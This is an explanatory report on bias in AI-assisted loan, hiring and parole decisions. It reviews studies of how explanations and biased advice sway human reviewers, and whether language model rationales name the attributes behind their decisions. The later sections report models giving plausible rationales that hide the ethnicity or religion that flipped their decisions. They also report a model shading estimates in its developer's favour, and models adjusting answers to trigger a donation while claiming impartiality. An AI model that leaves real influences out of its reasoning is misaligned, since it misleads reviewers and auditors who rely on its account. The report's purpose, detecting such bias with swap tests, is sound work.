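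Daish and colleagues write that they ran a simulation on synthetic data before the study and found that the variability from the unequal numbers of decisions was not significant. They give no figures, and the claim is hard to reconcile with the calculation above. They could settle the matter with their existing data by picking eight decisions at random from each condition and measuring the gaps again.

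They also report that 45% of decisions to deny parole were correct when participants worked alone, and 63% were correct with the charts. This increase may have a similar cause. Half of the candidates went on to reoffend, so anyone who is right 60% of the time overall must be right in more than half of their denials. An average of 45% suggests that participants who denied parole to nobody, or almost nobody, pulled the figure down. Such participants will be more common when each person makes eight decisions than when each makes 32.

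The charts may still have had some effect, but this experiment can't show it. There is stronger evidence that they were hard to use. Participants correctly identified the size of the AI's bias 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time, and they rated the screen with the chart as clearly less usable than the other two.

### Why the results point in different directions

Leaving parole aside, explanations that revealed a bias made decisions less equal in the loan and rental experiments and more equal in the biography experiment. One likely reason is that the biography explanations showed only gendered words, so a person who rejected those as reasons had no grounds left for accepting the recommendation. The loan chart included ordinary factors as well as sex, such as the size of the loan and the applicant's job, as real explanations usually do. A participant could disapprove of the use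 of sex and still find enough in the other factors to justify a refusal.

The attribute may also have seemed more relevant in some tasks than in others. The word "she" has no obvious bearing on whether someone is a professor. A participant could more easily suppose that women really do repay late, or that rentals with Black hosts really are cheaper, and both were true in the researchers' data. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, found a similar tendency when they asked 85 people about an imaginary system for detecting cancer. When respondents had no information about differences between two racial groups, they thought it fairest for the system to be equally accurate for both. When they read that models trained separately on each group had differed in accuracy, they tended to prefer a system that kept the difference. The survey measured opinions,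 not decisions, but it suggests that people accept a disparity more readily when there seems to be a reason for it, and a bar in a chart can look like a reason.

The kind of disclosure also matters. The bar for sex was case-level disclosure with no warning. The statement in the loan experiment was model-level disclosure, but it also called the disparity unfair and set a standard for decision makers. After reading it, participants became more willing to accept women. The experiment can't separate the effect of the approval rates from that of the instruction, and no participants saw a bar with its own warning, such as "the bank does not allow this factor."

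People also differ in how much they take from an explanation. In the first round of the loan study, participants who had trusted AI more beforehand made less equal decisions. Others may hardly have looked at the charts. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that, contrary to its initial assumption, not all of its participants read the AI's explanations in detail. The average effect of −13 points in the loan study could therefore combine a larger effect on people who studied the charts with no effect on those who skipped them.

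Despite these differences, reviewers' awareness of a bias was a poor predictor of their behavior in all the experiments. In the loan study, the participants who were most aware of a direct bias against women accepted fewer women. In the biography study, greater awareness was associated with more overrides, but the extra overrides were as likely to be mistakes as the others. No experiment found that an explanation helped people identify which recommendations were wrong. Accuracy in the loan study rose by 4 points as participants accepted fewer women, but the researchers had made women the worse risk in the data.

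### What participants could see in every condition

A fair test of blinding would give two groups of reviewers the same files and the same biased recommendations, but remove the bar for sex from one group's explanations. None of the four experiments did this. The rental listings always gave the host's race, the biographies always contained pronouns, and the parole files always included the candidate's sex, ethnicity and photograph. In the loan study, the group without a bar for sex had no bars at all. The study therefore shows that explanations that included sex were worse for women than no explanation, but not whether they were worse than explanations that left sex out.

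The loan arms that used universities came closest to hiding the attribute itself, but participants still saw the bias as a weight on the college. These arms also used a different model from the one that relied on sex, so any difference between the two sets of results could have several causes.

The biography experiment is a rough substitute for the missing comparison. To participants, the screen with job-related highlights was much like a blinded explanation. It left out gender and showed acceptable reasons for a recommendation that matched a gender stereotype. Participants who saw this screen considered the AI fairer than those who saw gendered highlights did. They also overrode it less, and their decisions had wider gaps between women and men. In particular, they corrected fewer of the men whom the AI had wrongly labeled professors.

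If a bank deleted the bar for sex from an explanation but left the recommendation unchanged, the remaining bars would make a biased refusal look well founded. These experiments aren't evidence against removing sex from the model or recalculating the score first, since nobody in them received a corrected recommendation.

None of the four studies tested loan officers, recruiters or parole board members. Professionals know the work better than someone who has practiced on a few invented cases, and they may face a complaint or a lawsuit over a bad decision. These differences could make them either quicker to reject a model that uses sex or more reluctant to depart from its advice. The little evidence on professionals is not encouraging. In an experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 1,411 human resources and banking staff followed a discriminatory AI as readily as a fair one.

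## Does seeing a person's group or a biased recommendation sway reviewers?

An explanation that names a sensitive attribute usually comes with a recommendation, and either could turn a reviewer against an applicant. If mentioning an applicant's sex primes reviewers, they should judge a woman more harshly when they see it mentioned, even if they get the same recommendation or none. If the recommendation anchors them, they should follow a biased one whichever group it favors, even if nothing on the screen mentions the bias. A bank that deleted the bar for sex from the explanation would prevent priming by that bar, but reviewers would still see the recommendation.

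### Predicting reoffending with race hidden or shown

In *The accuracy, fairness and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), Dressel and Farid asked online workers to predict whether real defendants from Broward County, Florida, would commit another crime within two years. Each worker read 50 short profiles giving the defendant's age, sex, current charge and criminal record. One group was also told the defendant's race. The workers received no recommendation from a model, and only the mention of race varied between groups.

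In Dressel and Farid's study, showing people a defendant's race made almost no difference to how accurately they predicted reoffending. Twenty people judged each defendant, and their majority vote was right 67% of the time when the profiles left out race (Inverse, *Common Computer Program Is Just as Bad as People at Predicting Recidivism*) and 66.5% of the time when they included it (Chicago Policy Review, *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*). The differences in accuracy and fairness between judgments made with and without race were not statistically significant. Lin, Jung and colleagues later got nearly identical results under similar conditions when they compared people with algorithms (*The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, 2020).

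Hiding race didn't make the predictions equal, though. Mallari, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Do I Look Like a Criminal?*, reanalyzed the individual answers of workers who weren't shown the defendants' race. Among defendants who did not reoffend, these workers wrongly predicted a new crime for 46.7% of Black defendants and 31.1% of White defendants. The gap of nearly 16 points must have come from the rest of the profile, presumably the criminal record above all.

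Mallari and colleagues suspected that workers had overlooked one small word in a block of text, so they ran the experiment again with 1,600 online workers in four groups. This time, some workers also saw a photograph from a research database that matched the defendant's age, race and sex. The last column of the table shows the rate of wrong predictions for Black defendants minus the rate for White defendants.

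| What workers saw | Defendants predicted to reoffend | Wrongly predicted to reoffend, Black | Wrongly predicted to reoffend, White | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No race | 54.7% | 48.6% | 37.8% | 10.8 |
| Race label | 55.1% | 47.7% | 38.7% | 9.0 |
| Photograph | 54.8% | 47.3% | 40.0% | 7.3 |
| Label and photograph | 53.1% | 44.7% | 38.2% | 6.5 |

Neither the label nor the photograph had a significant effect alone. Together they made workers slightly less likely to predict a new crime, though the change was significant only for Black defendants. The change came from female workers, while male workers' predictions hardly changed. Workers who saw both the label and the photograph therefore had the smallest racial gap in wrong predictions, the opposite of what we would expect if the information had primed a stereotype of Black criminality. They missed slightly more of the Black defendants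 who went on to reoffend, and their overall accuracy stayed the same.

Black and White defendants in the data had different records, so Mallari and colleagues ran a second experiment that removed this difference. Another 1,600 workers each judged three versions of each of 20 profiles, shown in mixed order. One version had a Black person's photograph and race label, one had a White person's, and one had an "Image Unavailable" icon and no race. Workers predicted a new crime for 54.0% of the Black versions, 55.0% of the White versions and 53.4% of the versions without race.

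These differences were statistically significant but tiny, and the two experiments disagree about whether showing race raises or lowers predictions overall. Mallari and colleagues suggest that photographs may have made workers more conscious that they were judging people, or that the icon itself changed how workers saw the defendants. Some workers may also have guessed that the study was about race and taken care to look fair. (A loan officer who knows that someone checks decisions for discrimination might do the same.)

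### Other evidence on priming

Two experiments that mainly studied biased advice also had people decide without advice, which further tests whether seeing a person's group is enough to cause bias. In one, participants read about men in a mental health crisis and chose whether to send medical help or the police. The researchers randomly varied whether each man was Black or White and whether the text mentioned that he was Muslim. In the other, participants compared résumés whose names and club memberships revealed the candidates' race. Neither experiment found a significant bias against the minority groups among people who decided without advice.

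The résumé experiment also came close to testing priming directly. Half of the participants first took an implicit association test, a timed task in which people sort words and pictures by race and social status, which kept them thinking about race and status together for about five minutes. These participants were then about 13 percentage points more likely to favor candidates who didn't fit the stereotype, such as Black candidates for well-paid jobs. The overall interaction between task order and job status was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was. If the effect is real, drawing attention to a stereotype made people resist it.

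In Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues' *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, human resources and banking staff who worked without an AI favored women over men and Germans over Italians. When asked beforehand, German and Italian participants tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality. The participants therefore acted partly on preferences they already had. Everyone saw each applicant's sex and nationality, so the experiment didn't test the effect of hiding them.

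None of these priming comparisons involved a claim that race counted against someone, like the one the jury heard in *Buck v. Davis*. The experiments on reoffending suggest that a bare mention of race does little, but they can't rule out harm from an official-looking claim that race predicts crime.

### Biased advice on résumés

Wilson, Sim and colleagues' résumé experiment, *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), shows how far a recommendation can sway people who are given no explanation. The participants were 528 members of the public in the United States. For each of several jobs, they had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were White, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was plainly unqualified. Earlier volunteers had rated the work histories, and the researchers used the four closest in quality for each job.

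Anyone who rejected the unqualified candidate had to choose either both White candidates and one of the others, or one White candidate and both of the others. Wilson and colleagues measured how often people chose both White candidates. They varied whether people saw an AI's advice and how strongly it favored one group. The moderate level of bias came from simulations with real language models. At the severe level, the AI recommended every candidate from one group and none from the other. The table gives the results for well-paid jobs such as construction manager and nurse practitioner.

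| AI's advice | Advice favored White candidates | Participants chose a White majority |
|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | 49% |
| Even-handed | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased toward White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severely biased toward White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severely biased against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

When the AI's bias was moderate, participants reproduced it almost exactly. They followed severe bias slightly less closely, but it still moved their choices by about 40 points in either direction. Participants favored whichever group the AI favored, so a stereotype brought to mind by the résumés could not explain this pattern.

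The 90% figure overstates the effect on any one candidate because everyone had to choose three of four good candidates. Even a participant who followed the severely biased advice usually chose one person from the disfavored group. If $p$ is the share of participants who chose a White majority, a White candidate's chance of an interview is $(1+p)/2$ and a qualified non-White candidate's is $1-p/2$. Without advice, both chances are about 75%. With severe bias toward White candidates, they are 95% and 55%. This is still a large effect, since the ratio between them is 0.58, well below the four-fifths threshold.

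The advice was also easy to follow because the candidates were about equally good, so participants gave up little in quality by following it. When one applicant is clearly stronger, recruiters have a better reason to disagree with the AI, and biased advice might sway fewer of them.

Participants with a low opinion of the AI were often still swayed by it. Among those who called its recommendations poor, severe bias against White candidates for well-paid jobs cut the share choosing a White majority by about 45 percentage points. Among those who said the advice was unimportant to them, severe bias changed choices by an average of only 4 points when it matched familiar stereotypes, but by 49 points when it contradicted them. Wilson and colleagues think the stereotypical bias was easier to notice. That would give some support to disclosure, but this part of the analysis was exploratory and nobody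 in the experiment received an explanation.

Many participants had some hiring experience, but this didn't help predict whose decisions changed. Few were professional recruiters, and none risked a bad hire or a lawsuit.

### Professionals who knew the AI discriminated

Gaudeul and colleagues tested 1,411 people in Italy and Germany who assess job or loan applicants for a living. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed addition or decided how much of a loan to repay. Participants earned more when they picked someone who had performed well or repaid more.

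A third of the participants had no AI, a third had a "fair" AI that ignored sex and nationality, and a third had a discriminatory AI that used both and strongly favored men. The discriminatory AI came with about as much disclosure as a bank could offer. Participants saw a table of how heavily it weighted sex and nationality, a grade for each of an applicant's characteristics (two plus signs for "male," for example), and a warning that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

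Participants followed neither AI closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Following either AI every time would have earned most participants significantly more than their own choices did. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as aversion to algorithms, not blind trust in them.

This weak influence still changed who benefited. Participants without an AI favored women, those with the fair AI showed no clear preference by sex, and those with the discriminatory AI favored men. The discriminatory AI also led participants to discriminate against Italians, and the fair AI didn't reduce bias by nationality. Participants' own preferences mattered about equally in all three groups, so the AI's influence added to those preferences.

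The experiment shows that professionals who knew about the bias, and could see it in each case, still let it affect their choices. It doesn't isolate the effect of disclosure, because everyone who received the discriminatory recommendations also received the weights and the warning. Disclosure might have reduced the harm or added to it.

One possible reason comes from interviews and workshops with 13 participants, who saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, even when these conflicted with their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. A loan officer might similarly read a bar for sex in an explanation chart as the bank's policy, since the bank chose the software.

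### An instruction or a warning flag

The experiment on mental health emergencies found that the wording of advice can matter as much as its content. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, recruited 438 clinicians from US and Canadian hospitals and 516 people without medical expertise. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis hotline. They were told to call the police only if they thought the man described might become violent, and otherwise to send medical help.

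Some participants had no AI advice. The others received advice from either an unbiased language model or a biased one that recommended calling the police much more often for Black or Muslim men. Some received this advice as an instruction, such as to call the police. Others received the same output as a description, with a flag for risk of violence when the model recommended the police and no flag when it recommended medical help.

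The researchers report odds ratios, where 1 means that participants were equally likely to call the police for both groups. If participants called the police for 30% of White men, an odds ratio of 1.54 would mean they called the police for about 40% of Black men in the same situations.

| | Clinicians, Black men | Clinicians, Muslim men | Non-experts, Black men | Non-experts, Muslim men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
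| No AI | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.73 |
| Biased instruction | 1.54* | 1.49* | 1.55* | 1.72* |
| Biased flag | 1.12 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.83 |

The comparison group for race is White men, and for Islam it is men whose religion the summary didn't mention. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference. Clinicians were about as vulnerable to the biased instruction as everyone else. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes a similar weakness in another medical task, where incorrect AI advice made clinicians choose antidepressants less accurately than they did without advice.

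Adam and colleagues conclude that flags let people keep their original, unbiased judgment, and the evidence partly supports this. A significant result for one wording and an insignificant one for the other don't prove that the wordings differ. A direct comparison based on the published confidence intervals shows a clear difference for Muslim men, among both clinicians (p ≈ 0.03) and non-experts (p ≈ 0.003). The evidence is weaker for Black men (p ≈ 0.25 for clinicians and p ≈ 0.07 for non-experts). Participants were certainly less inclined to follow flags than instructions overall. An instruction from the biased model to call the police nearly tripled the odds that a clinician would do so, while a flag from the same model had no detectable effect.

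The flags also had less influence than instructions when the model was unbiased. An instruction multiplied a clinician's odds of calling the police by 2.74, and a flag by 1.57. A bank that replaced "refuse" with a description of the risk might therefore protect some women from a biased model but make an unbiased one less useful.

### How race changed the weight of a risk score

A description alone can still strongly influence people, as Green and Chen (2019) found in *Disparate Interactions* when they gave people a numerical risk score. Their 554 online workers estimated the chance that defendants would commit a crime or miss a court date if released before trial. All the workers saw each defendant's race and sex, and about half also saw a score from a model that used neither.

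The researchers could measure the score's influence because both groups judged the same 500 defendants. For each defendant, they calculated

$$\text{influence} = \frac{t-c}{r-c},$$

where $r$ is the model's score, $c$ is the average estimate from workers who didn't see it, and $t$ is the average from workers who did. Suppose workers put a defendant's risk at 30% unaided and the score is 50%. If workers who see the score say 42%, its influence is 12/20, or 0.6. A value of 0 would mean that they ignored it, and a value of 1 that they adopted it.

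The average influence was 0.61, so workers gave the score more weight than their own judgment. The score may have influenced people more than the flags for violence did because workers had to produce a percentage and the model supplied one, whereas participants who saw a flag still had to decide whom to send. The influence on a loan officer who sees "47.5% chance of repayment" may fall between the two.

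When the score was lower than the workers' unaided estimate, it had almost the same influence for Black and White defendants. When it was higher, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for White defendants. So workers were more willing to accept a higher score for a Black defendant, even though the score hadn't used race.

Higher scores raised the average estimate by 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for White ones. This small difference wasn't quite significant (p = 0.076), but an analysis of individual answers found a similar difference that was significant (p = 0.003). Workers also responded more strongly to higher scores when defendants had more prior convictions, and prior convictions were more common among Black defendants. Some workers seem to have counted convictions twice, once through the score and once directly.

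Workers were also 36% more likely to go above the score for Black defendants than for White ones. But when Green and Chen controlled for other characteristics, such as age, charge and criminal record, race was no longer significantly associated with going above the score.

This is the best evidence that the two mechanisms can combine, with a person's race changing how readily reviewers accept a recommendation. It supports removing race from the file where feasible, but the experiment never hid race, and prior convictions could still produce part of the difference if race were removed. Deleting race from the explanation would not have helped, because the model didn't use race and the workers saw no explanation.

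Seeing the score also made workers more accurate and less likely to wrongly predict high risk. They still performed worse than the score alone, and their opinions of its fairness were unrelated to how its error rates differed by race among the defendants they saw.

### What remains after deleting the bar

The evidence that recommendations sway people is much stronger than the evidence that mentioning a person's group does. Biased advice changed decisions among recruiters, bankers, clinicians and members of the public. Race labels had tiny effects or none, and some of those effects favored Black defendants. In the rental experiment by Wang and colleagues, the gap between bids to Black and White hosts likewise depended far more on how biased the AI was than on whether it explained its estimates.

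The loan experiment by Goyal and colleagues is the main reason for caution. Participants accepted fewer women when they saw a bar for the applicant's sex, possibly because of priming. But they also accepted fewer women when they saw a bar for the applicant's university, which didn't mention sex, so the bars may simply have made participants more likely to follow the recommendation.

The worked example gives a rough idea of what is at stake. Suppose a loan officer would have put the woman's chance of repayment at 66.8%, the model's own figure without the sex term. The screen shows 47.5%. If the officer gives that number a weight of 0.61, as the workers in Green and Chen's experiment did on average, the officer's estimate becomes

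$$66.8 - 0.61 \times (66.8 - 47.5) \approx 55.0\%.$$

She has lost nearly 12 points because of the biased score, and she will lose just as many if the bank deletes the bar for sex. If the screen showed 66.8% instead, she would lose nothing. The weight comes from a different task with different people, so the exact figure means little, but she would still lose points unless officers ignored the biased score entirely.

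A bank that can't correct the score, perhaps because it uses a language model, could have the officer record a judgment before seeing the recommendation. Of the workers who told Green and Chen how they used the score, about half started from it and over a third formed their own view first. The two groups were equally accurate. Green and Chen didn't report whether the second group treated Black and White defendants more alike, which the bank would need to know.

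## Can explanations be trusted to name the attribute?

Telling the officer, hiding the attribute and telling only the auditor all assume that someone knows what the model relied on. The bank knows this for the logistic regression in the worked example, because the chart shows the arithmetic the model used. A language model's decisions come with no such exact account, and the model can write a convincing rationale that leaves out the factor that changed the decision.

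### Two ways to alter the chart

If the bank deletes the bar for sex from the woman's chart, the remaining bars are still accurate, but they add up to approval while the model recommends refusal, as the worked example showed.

The bank could remove the contradiction by moving the missing weight to a feature correlated with sex. For example, if women in its records have less steady employment on average, the bank could add the −0.8 to the employment bar.

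| | Chart with the weight moved | Actual model |
|---|---|---|
| Income | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| Loan amount | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Employment | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| Sex | (not shown) | −0.8 |
| Total | −0.1 (refuse) | −0.1 (refuse) |
| Total if employment counted for nothing | +0.5 (approve) | −0.3 (refuse) |

The chart now agrees with the recommendation, but it is false. It implies that the woman's employment cost her the loan, when her employment was actually helping her. An officer who trusted the chart might ask her for more payslips, or tell her to apply again once she has a steadier job, and neither would remove the −0.8. (Recalculating the score without sex, as in the split design for the loan desk, avoids both problems.)

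### A truthful chart that never mentions sex

A model can also disadvantage women when it has no sex term to hide. Suppose the bank drops the sex column and trains a new model on 1,000 women, 40% of whom repaid on time, and 1,000 men, 60% of whom did. Of the women, 200 went to women's colleges, and they repaid exactly as often as the other women. Everyone else, 800 women and 1,000 men, repaid at a rate of

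$$\frac{800 \times 0.4 + 1000 \times 0.6}{1800} \approx 51.1\%.$$

If the model knows only whether an applicant went to a women's college, it will learn the difference between the two groups in log-odds:

$$\ln\frac{0.4}{0.6} - \ln\frac{0.511}{0.489} \approx -0.45.$$

A graduate of a women's college then gets a bar of −0.45 labeled "college." The bar is accurate, since the model used the college and had no data on sex. But the college helps predict repayment only because its students are women. The other 800 women now get the same score as the men, so only the 200 graduates are still penalized.

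An officer could not tell from the chart that the college is standing in for sex, and participants in the loan experiment by Goyal and colleagues often missed this. Someone with the bank's records could check by comparing how often graduates of women's colleges and other women repay their loans. If the rates are the same, the college is only standing in for sex. If the graduates repay less often, the college may carry some information of its own.

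Language models can pick up much fainter proxies. In *Beyond the Name* (2026), Chen and Xiao wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and made 31 versions of each. The versions had no names, listed the same languages and differed only in a closing section on topics such as community work and hobbies. Nine models guessed whether the applicant's background was Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese, and they gave the intended answer 75.7% of the time. They were always right when the clues were explicit. With the faintest clues, the best model was right 69.0% of the time and the worst 8.6%.

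A model that can infer someone's background doesn't necessarily use it. When the same models scored the résumés against job descriptions, any effect shared by the minority applicants was less than 0.13 points out of 100.

In other tests, models did appear to use what they inferred. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added one line to anonymized résumés saying which university's alumni network the applicant belonged to. Several models favored applicants from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over those from Georgetown and Emory. Because a university can signal more than race, the researchers used a separate set of examples to find the pattern of activity inside the models that distinguished Black people from White people. Neutralizing that pattern removed most of the preference for Howard and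 Morehouse, which suggests that the models had been inferring race from the university.

### Changing one line and running the model again

Instead of reading a model's reasons, a tester can change the attribute and see whether the decision changes. Arcuschin and colleagues automated this attribute-swap test and ran it on seven models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. The models decided which of 1,336 job applicants to interview, which of 2,500 loan applications to approve and which of 1,500 students to admit to a university. The test has five steps:

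1. A separate language model reads 30 of the files, without seeing any decisions, and lists factors that might sway a biased decision maker.
2. For each factor, a language model writes two versions of a file that differ only in that factor, for instance by changing "he" to "she."
3. The model under test decides both versions and writes out its reasoning.
4. The software counts the pairs in which the decision flipped, separately for each direction. If the factor has no effect, the two counts should be about equal.
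5. Another language model reads the reasoning in the flipped pairs and checks whether it cites the factor as a justification.

Steps 4 and 5 test whether the factor meets the definition of an unverbalized bias, which includes a 30% limit on citations. The test is fairly lenient on the model, since even saying religion is "not a factor" counts as citing it.

In Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions, a line saying that the applicant belonged to a minority religion raised the approval rate by 3.7 percentage points. The published effect and significance level imply roughly 355 flips among the 2,500 pairs, about 224 of them in favor of the minority religion and 131 against:

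$$\frac{224-131}{2500} \approx 3.7\%.$$

A language model's decisions on borderline cases can change by chance, which may explain the 131 flips in the opposite direction. If chance produces as many flips one way as the other, it could account for about 262 of the 355, leaving about 93 caused by religion. The model is right not to mention religion when a flip happens by chance, so the finding that it cited religion in only 12.4% of flips (about 44) makes its reasoning look more misleading than it was. But even if all 44 citations were among the 93 flips that religion caused, the model would have left religion out of its explanations for about half of them.

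Claude Sonnet 4 was also the exception in loan decisions, where the other six models cited religion too often for it to count as unverbalized. In hiring, five of the seven models showed an unverbalized bias toward women, and five showed one toward applicants with Black-associated names, mostly of about 3 to 5 points. None of the unverbalized effects of gender or race favored men or White applicants. In many other cases the models did cite the attribute. In one test of race in hiring, for example, six of the seven cited it too often for it to count as unverbalized.

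### Plausible reasons for opposite decisions

A reviewer can't expect to find the bias by reading an explanation carefully, as one pair of loan applications shows. In both, a 55-year-old janitor with a stated income of $156,564 asked to borrow $115,486 for a motorcycle. When the application described the janitor as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that the income was far too high for the job, raised the possibility of fraud and refused the loan. When it described the janitor as African American, the model called the income strong and approved the loan. Overall, specifying a minority ethnicity raised approvals by 6.0 points, and the model cited ethnicity in 1.7% of the pairs where the decision changed.

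An officer reading the refusal would probably agree with it, since that income does need explaining for a janitor. The stated reason is relevant and might be correct. The refusal is unfair because the model applies that reason to one applicant and not the other, which nobody can see from a single rationale.

Karvonen and Marks had already found larger biases that the models' explanations also didn't mention. In a simple résumé test, models told not to discriminate showed almost no bias. But when the researchers made the task more realistic by describing the company's culture or asking for only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favor of Black and female applicants.

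Where models showed a significant bias and explained their decisions, the researchers searched the explanations for keywords and had GPT-4o read them. Neither method found any mention of race or gender. The researchers then examined Claude Sonnet 4 in a setting where its gap was 10 to 11 points. Its decision flipped for 63 résumés, and its reasoning did not acknowledge the applicant's race or gender for any of them.

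Karvonen and Marks suggest that this happens because a model can easily justify either decision about a résumé after the fact. If a model can solve a problem only by working through it step by step, its written steps may reveal more about how it reached the answer. Loan and hiring decisions are more like the résumé task.

Asking a model for reasons can also change its decisions. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, found that asking for reasons made older models, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, 15% to 40% less likely to hire an applicant, without reliably reducing bias. Results from testing a model that answers only yes or no may therefore not hold once the bank asks it to explain its decisions.

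### Models from 2026

The most recent test is from November 2026. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026), Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues had two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, score 572 CVs against job descriptions in 11 occupations. They then added one line to each CV that stated the person's gender, ethnicity or region of origin, or gave a name that suggested it. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on either model's scores or rankings.

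That is encouraging, but the scores varied so much between runs that the test could have missed a small bias. The researchers also tested JEV, a specialized model that returns probabilities instead of text and gives nearly the same score every time. It showed several statistically significant effects, but the largest was 0.37 points out of 100, which matters little in practice. GPT-6 Luna's scores varied about eight times as much between runs, enough to hide an effect of that size.

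The study measured scores and did not test whether written reasons were complete. The best recent evidence on that question comes from outside hiring and lending. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely it was that an AI investment bubble would burst. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the user was considering investing in Anthropic, its developer, than when the user was considering OpenAI, and it mostly didn't disclose this influence.

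In another task, models estimated quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, after being told that an answer on one side of a threshold would send money to a good cause. Claude models often adjusted their estimates until they reached the side that triggered the donation, while claiming to be impartial. Qwen and Gemini models were more likely to write that they were aiming for the donation. The task didn't involve a sensitive attribute, but it shows that leading models in 2026 could still omit an influence from their reasoning, and that some did so more than others.

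The direction of bias is just as hard to predict. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) reports that models favored female and Black candidates but penalized disabled ones, while *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found no significant differences in hiring by race or gender. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested six small models and found that women scored lower than equally qualified men when the job had an achievement-oriented title and its advertisement used words such as "competitive" and "decisive." The sensible response is to test the model the bank uses, with the bank's own instructions and forms, and to repeat the test after every update.

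### Getting the swap test right

A tester who runs each version of a CV only once can easily mistake noise for discrimination. When Ul Haq and colleagues added a line saying that a candidate was Asian, half of the candidates whom GPT-6 Luna had originally ranked in the top five for their occupation dropped out. But a line saying "White" displaced 39%, and an average rerun with unchanged CVs changed about 30% of the usual shortlist.

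This matters for the split design, in which software changes the applicant's sex and holds the case if the answer flips. In Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions, rerunning each application once with a different religion would have flipped 14% of the decisions, and chance could explain about three-quarters of those flips. Repeated runs would solve most of the problem. Suppose a model approves an application in 40% of runs when the applicant is a woman and in 60% when the applicant is a man. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the software would need about 94 runs of each version, by the same arithmetic as for 94 applicants of each sex. At the prices Ul Haq and colleagues paid to score CVs, those 188 runs would cost about $1.81 with GPT-6.1 Sol or 15 cents with GPT-6 Luna, which a bank can afford for a disputed loan.

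The form of the question also affects how much discrimination a test appears to find. Chen and Xiao had models compare two résumés and choose the better one. When the models couldn't declare a tie, they tended to pick whichever résumé came first, and the results implied a selection ratio of 0.39 relative to Anglo applicants, far below the four-fifths threshold. When they could, seven of the nine models did so at least 94% of the time, so the apparent discrimination came mostly from the forced choice. It is safer to have the model judge each version separately, as it would in real use.

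Stating the attribute may make a model look fairer than it is. Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, gave 14 models everyday moral dilemmas and either stated a person's race and gender or made the model deduce them from a logic puzzle. Identity information turned models against the person 4.4 percentage points more often when they had to deduce it than when it was stated. The researchers think an explicit label reminds models to be fair. However, the results also worsened for men and for White people, so some of the change may have come from having to solve a puzzle first. To guard against overestimating a model's fairness, a tester can vary names, pronouns and colleges as well as labels.

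A developer can also deliberately make an explanation method omit an attribute, which is another reason not to rely on the explanation alone. Arcuschin and colleagues gave a model preferences it was meant to leave out of its reasoning, and their test caught 34 of 40. It missed the other six because the software that checked the reasoning wrongly flagged ordinary financial terms as an admission of the bias.

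The swap test also covers only the inputs someone thinks to change. In the college example, the tester would have to change the college, because the model never sees the applicant's sex.

### What a missing reason is worth

A chart or rationale that doesn't mention an attribute is not evidence that the model didn't use it, but a swap test that finds no effect is, provided that the tester used enough files, repeated the runs and also changed the likely proxies.

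This changes what a bank that uses a language model would have to do under each of the three answers. To tell the officer that sex affected a recommendation, the bank would have to run the test and display the result, not just the model's rationale. The result might read "approved in 40% of runs as a woman and 60% as a man," which is the nearest equivalent to the bar of −0.8. If the bank stores the full rationale for an auditor, the auditor also needs to be able to run the model, because the sensitive reason may never have been in the rationale. A bank that wants to blind its officers may find nothing in the rationale to remove, even when the applicant's religion has changed the recommendation.

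## What the law allows a reviewer to do with the knowledge

Suppose the bank shows the bar for sex, and a loan officer sees that being a woman lowered an applicant's score by 0.8 and changed the recommendation from approval to refusal. The officer can refuse her anyway, override the recommendation in her case, start approving women generally, or stop and report the model. These choices carry very different legal risks, so the risk of disclosing the bar depends on which ones officers are likely to make.

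Most of the relevant law restricts using a sensitive attribute in a decision, and much less of it restricts telling a colleague that a model used one.

### Refusing her anyway

In the United States, the model in the worked example is unlawful before anyone opens the woman's file. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by sex in any aspect of a credit transaction. The official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the act, lets a scoring system use age under certain conditions but adds, in the version printed in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), "Besides age, no other prohibited basis may be used as a variable." If an officer refuses the woman credit, the refusal completes the bank's violation and is a plain case of disparate treatment.

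The bank can't defend itself by showing that women in its records repaid late more often. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), an employer made women pay more than men into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The Supreme Court accepted the statistic but ruled against the employer because Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on job discrimination, protects individuals, not just groups. Title VII doesn't cover loans, but a bank that relied on average repayment rates would be making much the same argument.

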